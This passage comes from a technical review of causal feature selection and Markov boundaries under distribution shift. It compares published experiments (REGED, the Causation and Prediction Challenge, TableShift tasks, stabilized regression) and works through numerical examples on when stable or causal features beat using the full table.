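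Wan and colleagues conclude that estimated boundaries rarely beat the full table. This is true for TabPFN but too broad for Ridge, which did better with the features Grow-Shrink selected than with the full table in almost every task at 200 features. Grow-Shrink's selection had the lowest precision and the highest recall in the results table. The win rates do not show how much accuracy Ridge gained, because they count wins of any size equally.

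### Why omissions usually cost more

F1 penalizes a missing member and an extra feature equally. To test whether both errors also harm prediction equally, Wan and colleagues removed members from the true boundary or added features from outside it. A missing member harmed prediction more than an extra feature in every comparison they report. The difference was greatest for LASSO, which can give an extra feature zero weight. For Ridge, the difference shrank as the number of features grew.

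In least-squares regression with a boundary of 20 features, 1,000 cases and a noise variance of 1, adding one redundant feature raises the expected squared error by about 0.001. Omitting a boundary feature whose partial correlation with the target is 0.3 raises it by about 0.10. As in the infection example, only the first increase shrinks as the sample grows.

Very weak members of the boundary are an exception. Leaving one out avoids the error from estimating its coefficient, and in this example that lowers the total error if its partial correlation is below about 0.03. The best set of features for a limited sample can therefore be smaller than the boundary.

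Most of the algorithms' errors were omissions of features that belong to the boundary, which do more harm than wrongly included features. HITON-MB had higher precision than recall at every table size. From their experiments with altered boundaries, Wan and colleagues estimate that TabPFN performs better on selected features than on the full table only if the selection's recall is above about 0.8. No algorithm reached that recall on average.

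Omitting only the spouses also hurts performance. When Wan and colleagues compared the full boundary with the target's parents and children alone, the boundary did better by 11 to 21 percentage points for TabPFN in tables of 200 to 800 features, and by 10 to 17 points for Ridge at every table size. A larger set, made by adding the boundary of each of its members to the target's boundary, did worse than the target's boundary alone but still beat the full table.

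### The Causation and Prediction Challenge

*Design and Analysis of the Causation and Prediction Challenge* (Guyon, Aliferis and colleagues, 2008) describes a competition that did include distribution shifts. For each of four tasks, entrants received three test sets and training data from a natural distribution. The first test set came from the same distribution, and in the other two an outside agent had manipulated some of the variables. Entrants had to predict a binary target and list the features they used.

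The causal graph matters most clearly in REGED, a task with 999 features and 500 training cases. Van Buggenhout (2016), in *Causal feature selection for predicting interventions*, explains that the data came from a simulator of gene activity trained on real measurements, and that the target was which of two subtypes of lung cancer a patient had. Each manipulated test set involved changes to 100 genes:

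- In REGED1, the agent manipulated one direct cause of the target, five of its most predictive direct effects and 94 genes outside its immediate neighbourhood.
- In REGED2, the agent manipulated one direct cause, all 13 direct effects and 86 other genes.

As in the manipulated variants of LUCAS, a manipulated direct effect becomes uninformative, while a manipulated direct cause remains useful.

Van Buggenhout trained random forests (ensembles of decision trees) on four sets of features. The table shows their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on each of the two subtypes. Random guessing would give 0.5.

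| Features in the model | REGED0 (natural) | REGED1 | REGED2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 999 | 0.816 | 0.511 | 0.501 |
| True boundary | 0.984 | 0.575 | 0.514 |
| True boundary without the members manipulated in REGED1 | 0.931 | 0.927 | 0.624 |
| Direct causes only | 0.812 | 0.808 | 0.823 |

The Markov boundary is by far the best feature set on natural data but little better than guessing on manipulated data. Removing its six manipulated members lowers the score by 5 percentage points on REGED0 and raises it by 35 on REGED1. The remaining set is close to the stable blanket for REGED1, but it omits the manipulated direct cause, which the stable blanket would keep. In REGED2, where every child shifts, the stable blanket consists of only the direct causes, which perform best there.

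Knowing which genes the agent manipulated gives a large advantage, and the organisers published that list for REGED1. In *A Strategy for Making Predictions Under Manipulation*, Brown and Tsamardinos (2008) propose a procedure that ends by selecting the target's Markov boundary in the manipulated distribution rather than the natural one.

Van Buggenhout suggests a way to detect manipulated features from test data without knowing the target's values. His method trains a separate model on each feature. If two models usually agree on the natural data but often disagree on the test data, the agent has probably manipulated one of the two features. With only two blood sugar meters, the method would show that one had shifted but not which one.

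### How the entrants did

Chang and Lin (2008) entered the challenge with a method that did not use causality, which they describe in *Feature Ranking Using Linear SVM*. They trained a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a weighted sum of the features, and ranked the features by the size of their weights. They submitted predictions from the top feature, the top two, the top four and so on. The method came first on REGED and on another task, CINA, second on SIDO and third on MARTI, a noisier version of REGED.

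The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The last column gives the organisers' estimate of the best achievable score, which they calculated using the known causal relationships. A 0 at the end of a dataset's name marks the natural test set.

| Test set | Linear model, all features | Linear model, top-ranked features | Best entry | Estimated maximum |
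|---|---|---|---|---|
| REGED0 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| REGED1 | 0.944 | 0.956 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| REGED2 | 0.744 | 0.839 | 0.860 | 0.954 |
| SIDO0 | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.947 |
| SIDO1 | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.753 | 0.789 |
| SIDO2 | 0.614 | 0.624 | 0.668 | 0.767 |
| CINA0 | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.979 | 0.979 |
| CINA1 | 0.835 | 0.845 | 0.898 | 0.898 |
| CINA2 | 0.610 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 0.891 |
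| MARTI0 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MARTI1 | 0.896 | 0.921 | 0.947 | 0.954 |
| MARTI2 | 0.728 | 0.761 | 0.798 | 0.827 |

Using every feature gave scores within 0.014 of the estimated maximum on the natural test sets, but 0.10 to 0.28 below it on the second manipulated sets. Even the best entries were 0.03 to 0.10 below the maximum on those manipulated sets.

The linear model's 0.944 on REGED1 is an AUC and the random forest's 0.511 is a balanced accuracy, so the two results can differ widely even apart from the difference in learners. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold between the two classes. If a manipulation raises every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC does not change, but the model may assign almost everyone to the same class and so classify patients poorly.

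Chang and Lin's scores also benefited from a competition rule under which the organisers used whichever number of top-ranked features did best on the test data. For CINA2, the best number was four out of 132, which raised the score from 0.610 to 0.816. Cross-validation on the training data, which a developer would normally use, favoured 64. For MARTI2, the best number was two, while cross-validation favoured 128. The method ranked useful features highly, but the training data didn't show how few of them to keep.

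Similar caution applies to scores for feature selection. According to *LUCAS and LUCAP*, the organisers scored a ranked list by how well it separated members of the boundary in the test distribution from all other features. Chang and Lin's list for REGED2 scored 0.997 out of 1. But with 999 features, that score means that about three features from outside the boundary ranked ahead of each member on average, and the prediction score was well below the estimated maximum.

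Cawley (2008), in *Causal & Non-Causal Feature Selection for Ridge Regression*, found that causal feature selection did not significantly improve accuracy on the challenge's datasets compared with non-causal selection or using all the features. In the random forest results for REGED, however, supplying the right features made a large difference. Together, these results suggest that the difficulty lay in finding those features.

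The organisers also devised a test for real data whose causal graph is unknown. They add artificial features called probes, which cannot cause the target because they are calculated from the real features. In the test data, they manipulate all the probes, so a model that relies on them should do badly. On LUCAP2, a small lung cancer example of this kind, Chang and Lin's ranking by weights reached an AUC of 0.916, while a ranking by how much accuracy fell without each feature reached 0.601.

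### Training on small shifts, testing on large ones

The challenge provided no manipulated training data with known target values. Pfister and colleagues, in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, simulated a more favourable case in which the training data come from several environments that already differ a little.

Stabilized regression fits a model to each of many sets of features. It discards sets whose models differ too much between the training environments, then averages the predictions of the most accurate remaining models. Averaging makes the result less dependent on any single stability test, which could be wrong.

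The first simulation used 1,000 random linear graphs with 11 variables each. In each graph, four variables other than the target shifted between environments. Each graph had five training environments and ten test environments, with 250 cases in each environment. The shifts changed the means of the four variables' noise terms by up to 1 in either direction in training and by up to 10 in testing.

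In 542 of the graphs, no child of the target shifted directly, so the stable blanket was the whole boundary. Nearly all the methods performed similarly there, including least squares on every feature. In the other 458, least squares and anchor regression generalised poorly. Anchor regression uses differences between environments but protects only against shifts of limited size. Stabilized regression did best. It outperformed instrumental variables regression, which is designed to protect against shifts of any size but gives noisier estimates.

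A second simulation with 1,001 variables and only 100 cases per environment led to the same conclusions. A child of the target shifted in 357 of the simulation's 1,000 graphs.

In the blood sugar example, such shifts can greatly increase a model's error. Suppose a model uses diet and the first meter, and the meter's calibration error is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1 across many training clinics. Least squares gives diet a weight of 4/7 and the meter 3/7, for an expected squared error of 0.57. If the calibration error at new clinics ranges from −10 to 10, the model's error rises to 6.6. A model that uses diet alone has an error of 1 at both the training clinics and the new ones.

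These simulations suit stabilized regression well because the largest test shifts are 20 times the noise terms' standard deviation of 0.5, and the target's own mechanism never changes. Some graphs have no safe features. The stable blanket was empty in 72 of the 458 graphs with a shifted child in the first simulation, and in 109 of the 357 in the second. In those cases, the safest prediction is the target's average.

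Checking every set of features becomes impractical beyond about 15 variables, so Pfister and colleagues first used LASSO to narrow the large tables to ten features. In *Causally-Guided Diffusion for Stable Feature Selection*, Malarkkan, Wang and colleagues (2026) search larger spaces by giving each feature a weight between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it.

Their method first collects many plausible selections from standard techniques and trains a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise, to generate similar ones. It then adjusts the selections to lower

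average loss + λ × variance of the loss across environments,

where λ sets how much stability matters. Scores from invariant causal prediction also steer the search towards features that appear invariant. Malarkkan and colleagues report that, on synthetic benchmarks and real tables with shifts, the method selected more stable features and predicted better in new environments than competing methods. The competitors included sparse regression and decision trees, which ordinarily make no use of the division into environments, so part of the advantage may come from that extra information rather than from the diffusion model.

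A set of features can also have a stable loss without having a stable relationship to the target, because the method trains a separate simple model in each environment. Suppose the first blood sugar meter is accurate at one training clinic and reads 2 too high at another. A separate model for each clinic can correct for the offset, so the full boundary has an error of 1/3 at both. Its average loss is lower than that of the stable blanket, whose error is 1/2, and its loss has no variance between clinics, so it scores better for every value of λ. The scores from invariant causal prediction would have to correct this mistake.

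The opposite mistake is also possible. In the earlier example of covariate shift, the relationship between smoking and lung cancer is the same at every hospital, but the expected loss is higher where more patients smoke. The penalty would count this difference in loss as instability.

### When the extra feature is one that shifts

In SCM3K, including an extra feature does little harm compared with leaving out a needed one, because the extra feature's true weight is zero. Whether this still holds after a shift depends on why the model gives the feature any weight.

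Suppose a model of infection severity uses the true Markov boundary (fever, coughing and allergy) plus days off work, and trains on 1,000 patients. New sick-leave rules then raise everyone's days off by one standard deviation, or about 3.3 days. Because the model gives days off a weight close to zero, including them adds only about 0.003 to the expected squared error. Leaving out allergy would have added more, 0.045.

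An extra feature that is harmless alongside the full boundary can become harmful when a member of the boundary is missing. After one test gave the wrong result, IAMB selected only fever and days off work. The model then uses days off as a proxy for coughing, with a weight of 2/17. The new rules raise its error from 0.588 to 0.740, while the error of the model that uses the true boundary stays at 0.5.

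A child whose mechanism shifts is even riskier to include, because it has a substantial weight even when the algorithm makes no mistakes. As with the miscalibrated blood sugar meter, the error it adds grows with the square of the shift, so once the shift is large enough, leaving the feature out becomes better than including it.

Van Buggenhout gives an example using P1000, a simulated dataset whose target has three parents and two children. In the manipulated test data, he changed one parent, both children and nine other features. The table gives the mean absolute error of random forests.

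| Features in the model | Natural test data | Manipulated test data |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.110 | 0.733 |
| True boundary | 0.096 | 0.803 |
| Parents only | 0.100 | 0.092 |

Leaving out the two children raises the error by about 0.004 on natural data, while including them raises it by 0.711 on manipulated data. After the manipulation, the forest has a higher error with the Markov boundary than with the full table, probably because the full table lets it rely partly on other features, some of which the manipulation did not change.

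The more the children improve prediction, the more common shifted cases must be before it is better to leave them out. For P1000, using only the parents gives a lower average error if more than about 0.5% of future cases come from the manipulated distribution. For REGED, where the children are much more informative, using only the parents gives a higher average accuracy only if more than about 36% of future cases resemble REGED2.

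## Real tables with natural shifts

On real tables, models that use every available feature have usually predicted better in new settings than models that use only likely causes of the target. The largest comparison, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024), covers 16 classification tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each table contains several domains, such as racial groups, so the researchers could train a model in one domain and test it in another. The shifts between domains are natural rather than experimental, and nobody knows the true causal graphs.

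### Comparing likely causes with all features

Without a graph, Nastl and Hardt had to judge which features cause each target. They consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner, and sorted features as follows:

- A feature is causal if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it.
- A feature is arguably causal if it meets that standard, if it affects the target but the target may also affect it, or if an effect on the target is plausible but uncertain.
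- A feature is anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

One task is to predict from survey answers whether a person has a diabetes diagnosis, with racial groups as the domains. The causal features are sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The arguably causal features also include obesity, diet, alcohol, exercise and mental health. Obesity raises the risk of diabetes, for example, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain. High blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease and strokes are anti-causal. Health insurance is also anti-causal, because the cost of treatment encourages people with diabetes to get insured.

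Five of the tasks have anti-causal features. In the table, the arguably causal features include the causal ones.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| High blood pressure | 18 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |
| Poverty | 54 | 43 | 15 | 6 |

For each set of features, Nastl and Hardt trained ensembles of decision trees, several kinds of neural network, and methods designed for distribution shift. They tuned each method using only data from the training domains. The main results involve about 42,000 models.

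In all 16 tasks, models using the full table had the highest accuracy in both the training domains and the new ones, within the margin of error. Models using the arguably causal features did better than those using the causal features in all 16, again within the margin of error. In seven tasks, models using the causal features did little more than predict the more common outcome for everyone.

The size of the advantage varied widely. For diabetes, accuracy in the new domain was between about 82.5% and 83.5% whichever features the model used. For income, it ranged over about 20 percentage points.

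The causal features were also less stable in seven tasks, where accuracy fell significantly more between domains with them than with the full table. They did better on this measure only for hospital mortality, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone.

Algorithms that look for causes or invariant relationships did not change the overall result. Eight tasks had enough training domains for methods such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for a representation of the data for which the same classifier is best in every training domain. None of these methods beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. Another algorithm listed weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, though this is more plausibly an effect.

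Since some of the causal labels could be wrong, Nastl and Hardt also removed one causal feature at a time and tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Subsets clearly beat the full table in only one task, predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly. All of those subsets left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding, which is almost certainly a cause of the outcome. This may be because students in different domains find different skills hard, which would be a change in the target's own mechanism.

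Sampling random subsets is a thorough check only for small tables. The task on lead exposure in children has seven features, which give 128 subsets, so 500 draws could cover nearly all of them. The diabetes task has more than 33 million subsets, so a well-chosen one, such as the stable blanket, might still beat the full table.

### Adding effects of the target

The results for anti-causal features come closest to a test of the Markov boundary. In all five tasks that had these features, they predicted no better on their own than a constant guess in the training domains. In two of the tasks, they did extremely badly in the new domain. But in all five, adding them to the causal or arguably causal features improved accuracy in the new domain.

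Features that seem useless alone can improve accuracy together, because accuracy depends only on whether the model predicts the right outcome. Suppose 15% of people have diabetes, and obesity and high blood pressure are each three times as common among them as among other people. Suppose also that the two conditions are independent within each group. Either condition alone raises the probability of diabetes to 35%, so the model still predicts no diabetes. Both together raise it to 61%, so the model predicts diabetes.

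Adding effects to causes expands the feature set from the target's parents towards its Markov boundary. Performance improved in all five tasks, which suggests that the extra information from the effects outweighed any harm from shifts in their mechanisms. The combined set may still lack some spouses, which would leave the model exposed to shifts in them, as in the infection example when allergy was missing. Other spouses are probably already among the arguably causal features. For example, obesity contributes to both high blood pressure and diabetes.

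Nastl and Hardt did not test the boundary itself, which is unknown in these data. When data are plentiful, the full table predicts as well as the boundary, so the full table's success is some evidence for the boundary over the parents. It doesn't show whether leaving out the features outside the boundary would help. Any benefit may well be small for tables with a few dozen columns. XGBoost gained little from the true boundary even in SCM3K, where most tables were much wider.

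### Why the likely causes did worse

The theoretical case for using only the causes assumes that the model includes all the target's direct causes and that the target's mechanism stays the same. A cautious list of causes easily breaks the first assumption. For example, the four causal features for diabetes do not include obesity. If obesity is more common in a new group, people of the same sex, education, marital status and smoking history will have a higher risk of diabetes there. The target's distribution given all its direct causes may stay the same even though its distribution given only some of them changes.

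The second assumption can fail because the same cause often has different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt give the example of smaller school classes, which improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California.

Even when both assumptions hold, relying on causes alone works better than using the full boundary only if the other features shift a lot. In the blood sugar example, the full boundary did better than diet alone until the first meter was badly miscalibrated. Natural shifts may often be milder than that. In the diabetes task, accuracy fell by between four and five percentage points in the new domain, and part of that drop could reflect a different rate of diabetes. In the simulated REGED data, by contrast, manipulating all the target's children made predictions from the boundary little better than guessing.

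Nastl and Hardt also suggest that the domains may be reweighted versions of one another, in which case the best classifier would be the same in all of them. This is true if the weights depend only on the features (covariate shift), but it can be false if they also depend on the target. Suppose 40% of people with certain features have a disease, so the best prediction is that they don't have it. If people with the disease get twice the weight in a new domain, the figure becomes 57%, and the best prediction is that they do.

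### Shifts in hidden common causes

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) attributes the success of models that use all the features to hidden common causes. It defines a hidden confounding shift as a change in the distribution of an unrecorded variable U that affects both the features and the target. For example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and who receives food stamps.

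The effect of such a shift is clear from a formula in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders* (Prashant, Khatami and colleagues, 2025). For a discrete U, it reads

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, u) × P(u | x),

where the sum runs over the values of U. If U becomes more or less common, the weights P(u | x) change, and so does the relationship between the recorded features and the target, much as it did under a new prescribing policy in the opening example.

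Suppose a drug helps patients recover, and doctors give higher doses to sicker patients. The table records the dose X and the recovery score Y, but not the severity of the illness U:

X = U + ε₁

Y = X − 2U + ε₂

The noise terms have variance 1. For simplicity, all patients at a given hospital are equally ill, and severity is normally distributed across hospitals with mean 0 and variance 9.

Within each hospital, one more unit of the drug is associated with one more unit of recovery. In the pooled data, it is associated with 0.8 units less, because high doses indicate a hospital with very ill patients. The pooled regression has an expected squared error of 4.6. A model that used the drug's true effect but ignored severity would have an error of 37, so knowing the causal effect is not enough to predict well.

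A proxy for the hidden cause can help. Suppose the data also include a temperature score, W = U + ε₃, where ε₃ has variance 1. In this example, temperature and recovery do not affect each other. Another option is to give the model each hospital's average dose, which reveals severity almost exactly if the hospital has many patients. The table shows the expected squared errors.

| Features in the model | Training hospitals | New hospital with severity 6 | Training hospitals, but temperature reads 2 too high |
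|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 4.60 | 5.68 | 4.60 |
| Dose and temperature | 2.89 | 3.19 | 6.48 |
| Dose and hospital's average dose | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Temperature is neither a cause nor an effect of recovery, but it belongs to recovery's Markov boundary among the recorded variables because unrecorded severity links the two. Including it makes the model more accurate when severity shifts but less accurate when the thermometer becomes faulty. Aspirin, a proxy for smoking in the opening example, reduced the model's accuracy for the same reason. Whether a proxy helps therefore depends on whether the hidden cause or the proxy's own mechanism is more likely to shift.

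Reddy and colleagues' theory measures how much information I(Y; Ŷ) a prediction Ŷ carries about the target. Let φ be the features, or a representation computed from them, and E the environment. The information then splits into

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The first term is the information the features give about the target within each environment, and the last is the information the prediction fails to use. Reddy and colleagues argue that under hidden confounding shift the two brackets are zero if the features are all causes or all effects of the target. They conclude that a model should learn relationships specific to each environment as well as invariant ones. The model with the hospital's average dose does this, since it adjusts its predictions to each hospital.

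The brackets are not always zero, however. In the hospital example, the dose carries 0.50 bits of information about recovery within a hospital but 0.63 bits in the pooled data. Conditioning on the target can strengthen the link between the features and the environment, because the target is a collider, but it can also weaken that link, because the target is an effect of U and partly reveals it. The argument accounts only for the first effect. In this example, conditioning on recovery reduces the information that the dose carries about the hospital from 1.66 bits to 1.53. The case for using proxies does not depend on this step. Adding temperature reduces the information that the hospital's identity still carries about recovery from 1.10 bits to 0.77.

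Reddy and colleagues tested their explanation on eight datasets from the TableShift benchmark, using Nastl and Hardt's labels. Most of Nastl and Hardt's tasks also came from TableShift. The table gives average percentage accuracy in new domains. Group DRO minimizes the loss in the worst-performing environment, and VREx penalizes differences in loss between environments.

| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
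|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| Neural network | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group DRO | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| VREx | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Every method did better with the full table than with the causal features. But only XGBoost and IRM did better with the full table than with the arguably causal features, so the results give mixed support to the idea that non-causal proxies help. The results average over five random settings of each method, while Nastl and Hardt tuned their models, which may explain why the full table did less well here. *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that boosting, the technique behind XGBoost, handles hidden confounding shifts in real tables better than methods designed for distribution shift.

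The evidence that hidden confounding caused the shifts is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found changes in the features, in the target and in the relationship between them, and took this combination as a sign of hidden confounding, but changes in the mechanisms of recorded variables could also produce it. Their estimates of how much information the environment adds about the target once the features are known also look unreliable. Seven of the eight are between 1.88 and 2.13, but for a yes-or-no target this quantity can't exceed 1 bit.

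In simulated data with a known hidden common cause, each added proxy reduced the prediction error. This confirms that the explanation can work, but not that it accounts for the results on real tables.

### Using a few labelled cases from the new setting

Data from the original setting alone cannot show which features will be stable in a new one. In *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) ask how much a few labelled cases from the new setting can help. Their learner trains a model on the original data for each of several candidate feature sets, then uses the new cases to choose among the models.

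Their example is about skin cancer, with two causes (X₁ and X₂) and two symptoms (X₃ and X₄):

Y = X₁ + X₂ + ε

X₃ = Y + ε₃

X₄ = Y + ε₄

The causes and the noise terms are independent with variance 1. The new population has a different skin tone, which shifts X₃ by t. Both causes also shift by t. X₄ does not shift, but the learner doesn't know this in advance.

The expected squared errors in the new population are the same as in the blood sugar example: 1 for a model using both causes, 1/2 for one using the stable blanket (both causes and X₄), and 1/3 + t²/9 for one using all four features.

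The example also shows that a model can do badly when it uses an incomplete list of causes. Suppose the training data come from two populations that differ only in X₁. Invariant causal prediction then outputs X₁ alone, as it did for diet after the change of diet. But X₂ shifts in the new population, so a model based on X₁ has an error of 2 + t². For t = 3, its error is 11, while the model that uses all four features has an error of 1.33. Some of the causal sets in Nastl and Hardt's tasks may have failed in the same way.

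The number of labelled cases the learner needs depends on the margin Δ, the difference between two candidates' errors in the new setting. Kostin and colleagues prove that, for two candidates, about 1/Δ cases are enough if the original dataset is large and the better candidate is close to the best possible linear model. They also prove that no method can work reliably with far fewer. The table applies this rule to the choice between the stable blanket and all four features.

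| Shift t | Better choice | Margin Δ | 1/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All four features | 0.167 | 6 |
| 1 | All four features | 0.056 | 18 |
| 1.2 | All four features | 0.007 | 150 |
| 3 | Stable blanket | 0.833 | 1.2 |

The last column shows only relative difficulty, because the theorem leaves out constant factors and also requires a minimum number of cases that grows with the number of features. The choice is hardest when the two candidates are almost equally good, but then choosing the wrong one does little harm.

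The obvious method is to pick whichever model has the lowest error on the new cases. Its general guarantee needs about 1/Δ² cases, or 22,500 for t = 1.2. Kostin and colleagues get closer to 1/Δ by combining models:

1. Split the new cases into two halves, and train a model on the first half alone.
2. Discard every candidate whose predictions differ too much from that model's. If no candidate remains, use the model trained on the new cases.
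3. Use the second half to find a good weighted average of the remaining candidates. Discard any candidate that is too far from this average, and repeat until there is nothing more to discard.

Step 2 limits the risk that the original data make predictions worse than the new cases alone would.

In linear models where the shifts add to the variables, the error of an unstable set generally grows with t², while that of a stable set does not change. When the shift is large, a few cases are therefore enough to rule out the unstable sets. They may not be enough to find the best stable set, because the margin between the two causes and the stable blanket is 1/2 however large the shift.

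In simulations of the skin cancer example, the procedure switched from the full table to the stable blanket as the shift grew. With only four new cases, it made more mistakes at medium shifts, especially when it had many candidates to consider, but it did much better with eight.

Kostin and colleagues also tested their procedure on measurements from a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a light source, polarizing filters and sensors. The task was to predict one sensor's reading after an intervention absent from the training data. Among the models trained only on the original settings, the one that used all the features had the highest error. Invariant causal prediction and anchor regression both did better. Their procedure had a low error even with few labelled cases.

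The ranking in the light tunnel is the reverse of the one Nastl and Hardt found, probably because the intervention caused a strong shift in a system with fairly stable physical mechanisms. Gene activity in human cells was less favourable to causal methods. Kostin and colleagues used the activity of nine genes to predict that of a tenth when an experiment suppressed one of the nine. The invariance test rejected all 512 possible sets of predictor genes, so the procedure had to choose among all of them. The test probably rejected every set because many other genes act as hidden common causes and some relationships are not linear.

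### Studies that report gains from selection

Some studies of real data report benefits from selecting stable or causal features, but they make different comparisons from Nastl and Hardt's. The main application in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, for example, is a search for proteins involved in making cholesterol. The data are 315 liver samples from mice of 57 inbred strains, fed either a low-fat or a high-fat diet. The target is the level of Hmgcs1, a protein known to help produce cholesterol, and the features are the levels of thousands of other proteins.

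The analysis treats the two diets as environments and runs stabilized regression in two ways. One version keeps only sets of proteins whose relationship with Hmgcs1 is the same on both diets, and the other doesn't require this. Repeating both on random subsets of the data shows how often each selects a given protein. Proteins selected mainly by the second version probably have a relationship with Hmgcs1 that depends on diet.

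Many of the proteins the method selected most often are in the known cholesterol pathway or a neighbouring one. This overlap is useful for generating hypotheses, but it measures agreement with known biology rather than accuracy in a new environment. It also doesn't show that the selected proteins are causes of Hmgcs1 or members of its Markov boundary, because proteins in the same pathway often rise and fall together under shared control. With only two diets to compare, the method can't detect relationships that would change for reasons other than diet.

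In *Causally-informed Deep Learning towards Explainable and Generalizable Outcomes Prediction in Critical Care*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) do test predictions after a shift. Their model, cDEEP, predicts whether a patient in intensive care will have any of six outcomes in the next 24 hours, including acute kidney injury, sepsis and death. They trained it on patients aged 75 or younger and tested it on more than 50,000 older patients. They report that it generalized better than various other algorithms.

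cDEEP identifies causes from the data rather than from expert judgment. Training alternates between improving a neural network's predictions and revising the probability that each variable is a direct cause of each outcome. The final model uses between 17 and 27 of the 39 variables, depending on the outcome. For kidney injury, the variables include blood creatinine level. Doctors use creatinine to diagnose this condition because it reflects how well the kidneys work, so Nastl and Hardt's rules would probably not count it as a cause.

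The order of events helps explain the difference. All the measurements come before the period that the model predicts, so without hidden common causes the boundary would consist only of direct causes, as in the hard disk example. But existing kidney damage can be a hidden common cause that raises creatinine now and leads to a diagnosis tomorrow, so creatinine can belong to the boundary without being a cause. A search for variables that improve prediction is likely to select such markers, so cDEEP's "causal" variables may be closer to the boundary than to the direct causes.

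Age is one of the 39 variables, and none of the ages in the test group occur in the training data. A model that uses age therefore has to extrapolate, whether or not age is a cause. Better results on older patients could come partly from avoiding this extrapolation by leaving out age.

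## What happens when the variables are features inside a neural network

*A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* defines a target's Markov boundary relative to a set of candidate variables, so changing the set can change the boundary. For a hospital's table, the natural set is the columns, but for a neural network there are many possible sets. Each layer turns its input into a vector with one number per unit. A researcher can use as variables the units themselves, directions (weighted sums of units), or the features in a dictionary trained to describe the layer.

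### The choice of coordinates

Suppose Y = X₁ + noise, and X₂ is irrelevant. X₁, X₂ and the noise are independent and normal with variance 1. The boundary of Y is {X₁}, and the best prediction has an expected squared error of 1. Now suppose a layer has two units that hold rotated versions of these variables:

Z₁ = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and Z₂ = (X₁ − X₂)/√2.

The rotation loses no information, because X₁ = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2. A model that uses both units still has an error of 1, but dropping either unit raises the error to 1.5, so the boundary is now {Z₁, Z₂}. Selecting units cannot remove the irrelevant variable, because each unit contains some of it.

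Wider layers make this worse. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small has layers with 768 units. If such a layer spread X₁ evenly over all its units, every unit would belong to the boundary, but dropping any one of them would raise the error by only 0.0013. A test of partial correlation would need about 6,800 cases to detect each unit's contribution with 80% power at the 5% level. With less data, an algorithm would miss many units, and dropping half of the layer's units would again raise the error to 1.5.

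Rotation is more harmful when one of the mixed variables shifts. Suppose X₂ is an effect of Y, and its readings are c too high in a new environment:

Y = X₁ + ε

X₂ = Y + ε₂ + c

X₁ and both noise terms have variance 1, and c is 0 in training. The Markov boundary is {X₁, X₂} and the stable blanket is {X₁}. The table shows the errors of models that keep their training weights.

| Features in the model | Error in training | Error when c = 3 |
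|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁ and X₂ | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Z₁ | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| Z₂ | 1.50 | 3.75 |
| Z₁ and Z₂ | 0.50 | 2.75 |
| None | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The best prediction in training is (X₁ + X₂)/2, which equals Z₁/√2, so the Markov boundary among the units is Z₁ alone. But Z₁ combines the stable cause, X₁, with the shifting effect, X₂. The only stable subset of the units is the empty set, and predicting from it gives twice the error of predicting from X₁.

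The layer still contains the stable information, since adding the two units recovers X₁. A method that can only keep or drop whole units will never find it, but one that searches over directions could if it has data from more than one environment. If c differs between training environments, the averages of Z₁ and Z₂ both change while the average of their sum does not.

*DSReg* (2026), which develops a method for recovering the individual variables behind a system's behaviour, describes the same problem for models limited to a few inputs. Its test model predicts each coordinate's next change from the one or two inputs most correlated with that change. This restriction is close to correct in the physical coordinates, where each variable depends on few others. In rotated coordinates, every input mixes all the physical variables, so the restricted model makes systematic errors that more data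 would not fix.

### When one feature makes the rest redundant

A trained network also computes a feature that can replace all the others, namely its own output. Let S be the distribution that the model predicts for the target, and suppose the model is optimal on the training distribution. Then

P(Y | all features, S) = P(Y | all features) = S,

so Y is independent of every other feature given S. If the list of variables includes the output, the output alone is a Markov boundary.

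In the earlier blood sugar example, the features are diet (X₁) and two meters (X₂ and X₃), and the optimal score in training is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃)/3. Once the score is known, the three features add no further information about blood sugar in training. At the new clinic, where the first meter reads c too high, the average score rises by c/3. It would rise by the same amount if a change of diet raised everyone's blood sugar by c/3. The predictions would be too high in the first case and correct in the second, but the scores would have the same distribution. Someone who could see both meters could tell that they disagree at the new clinic.

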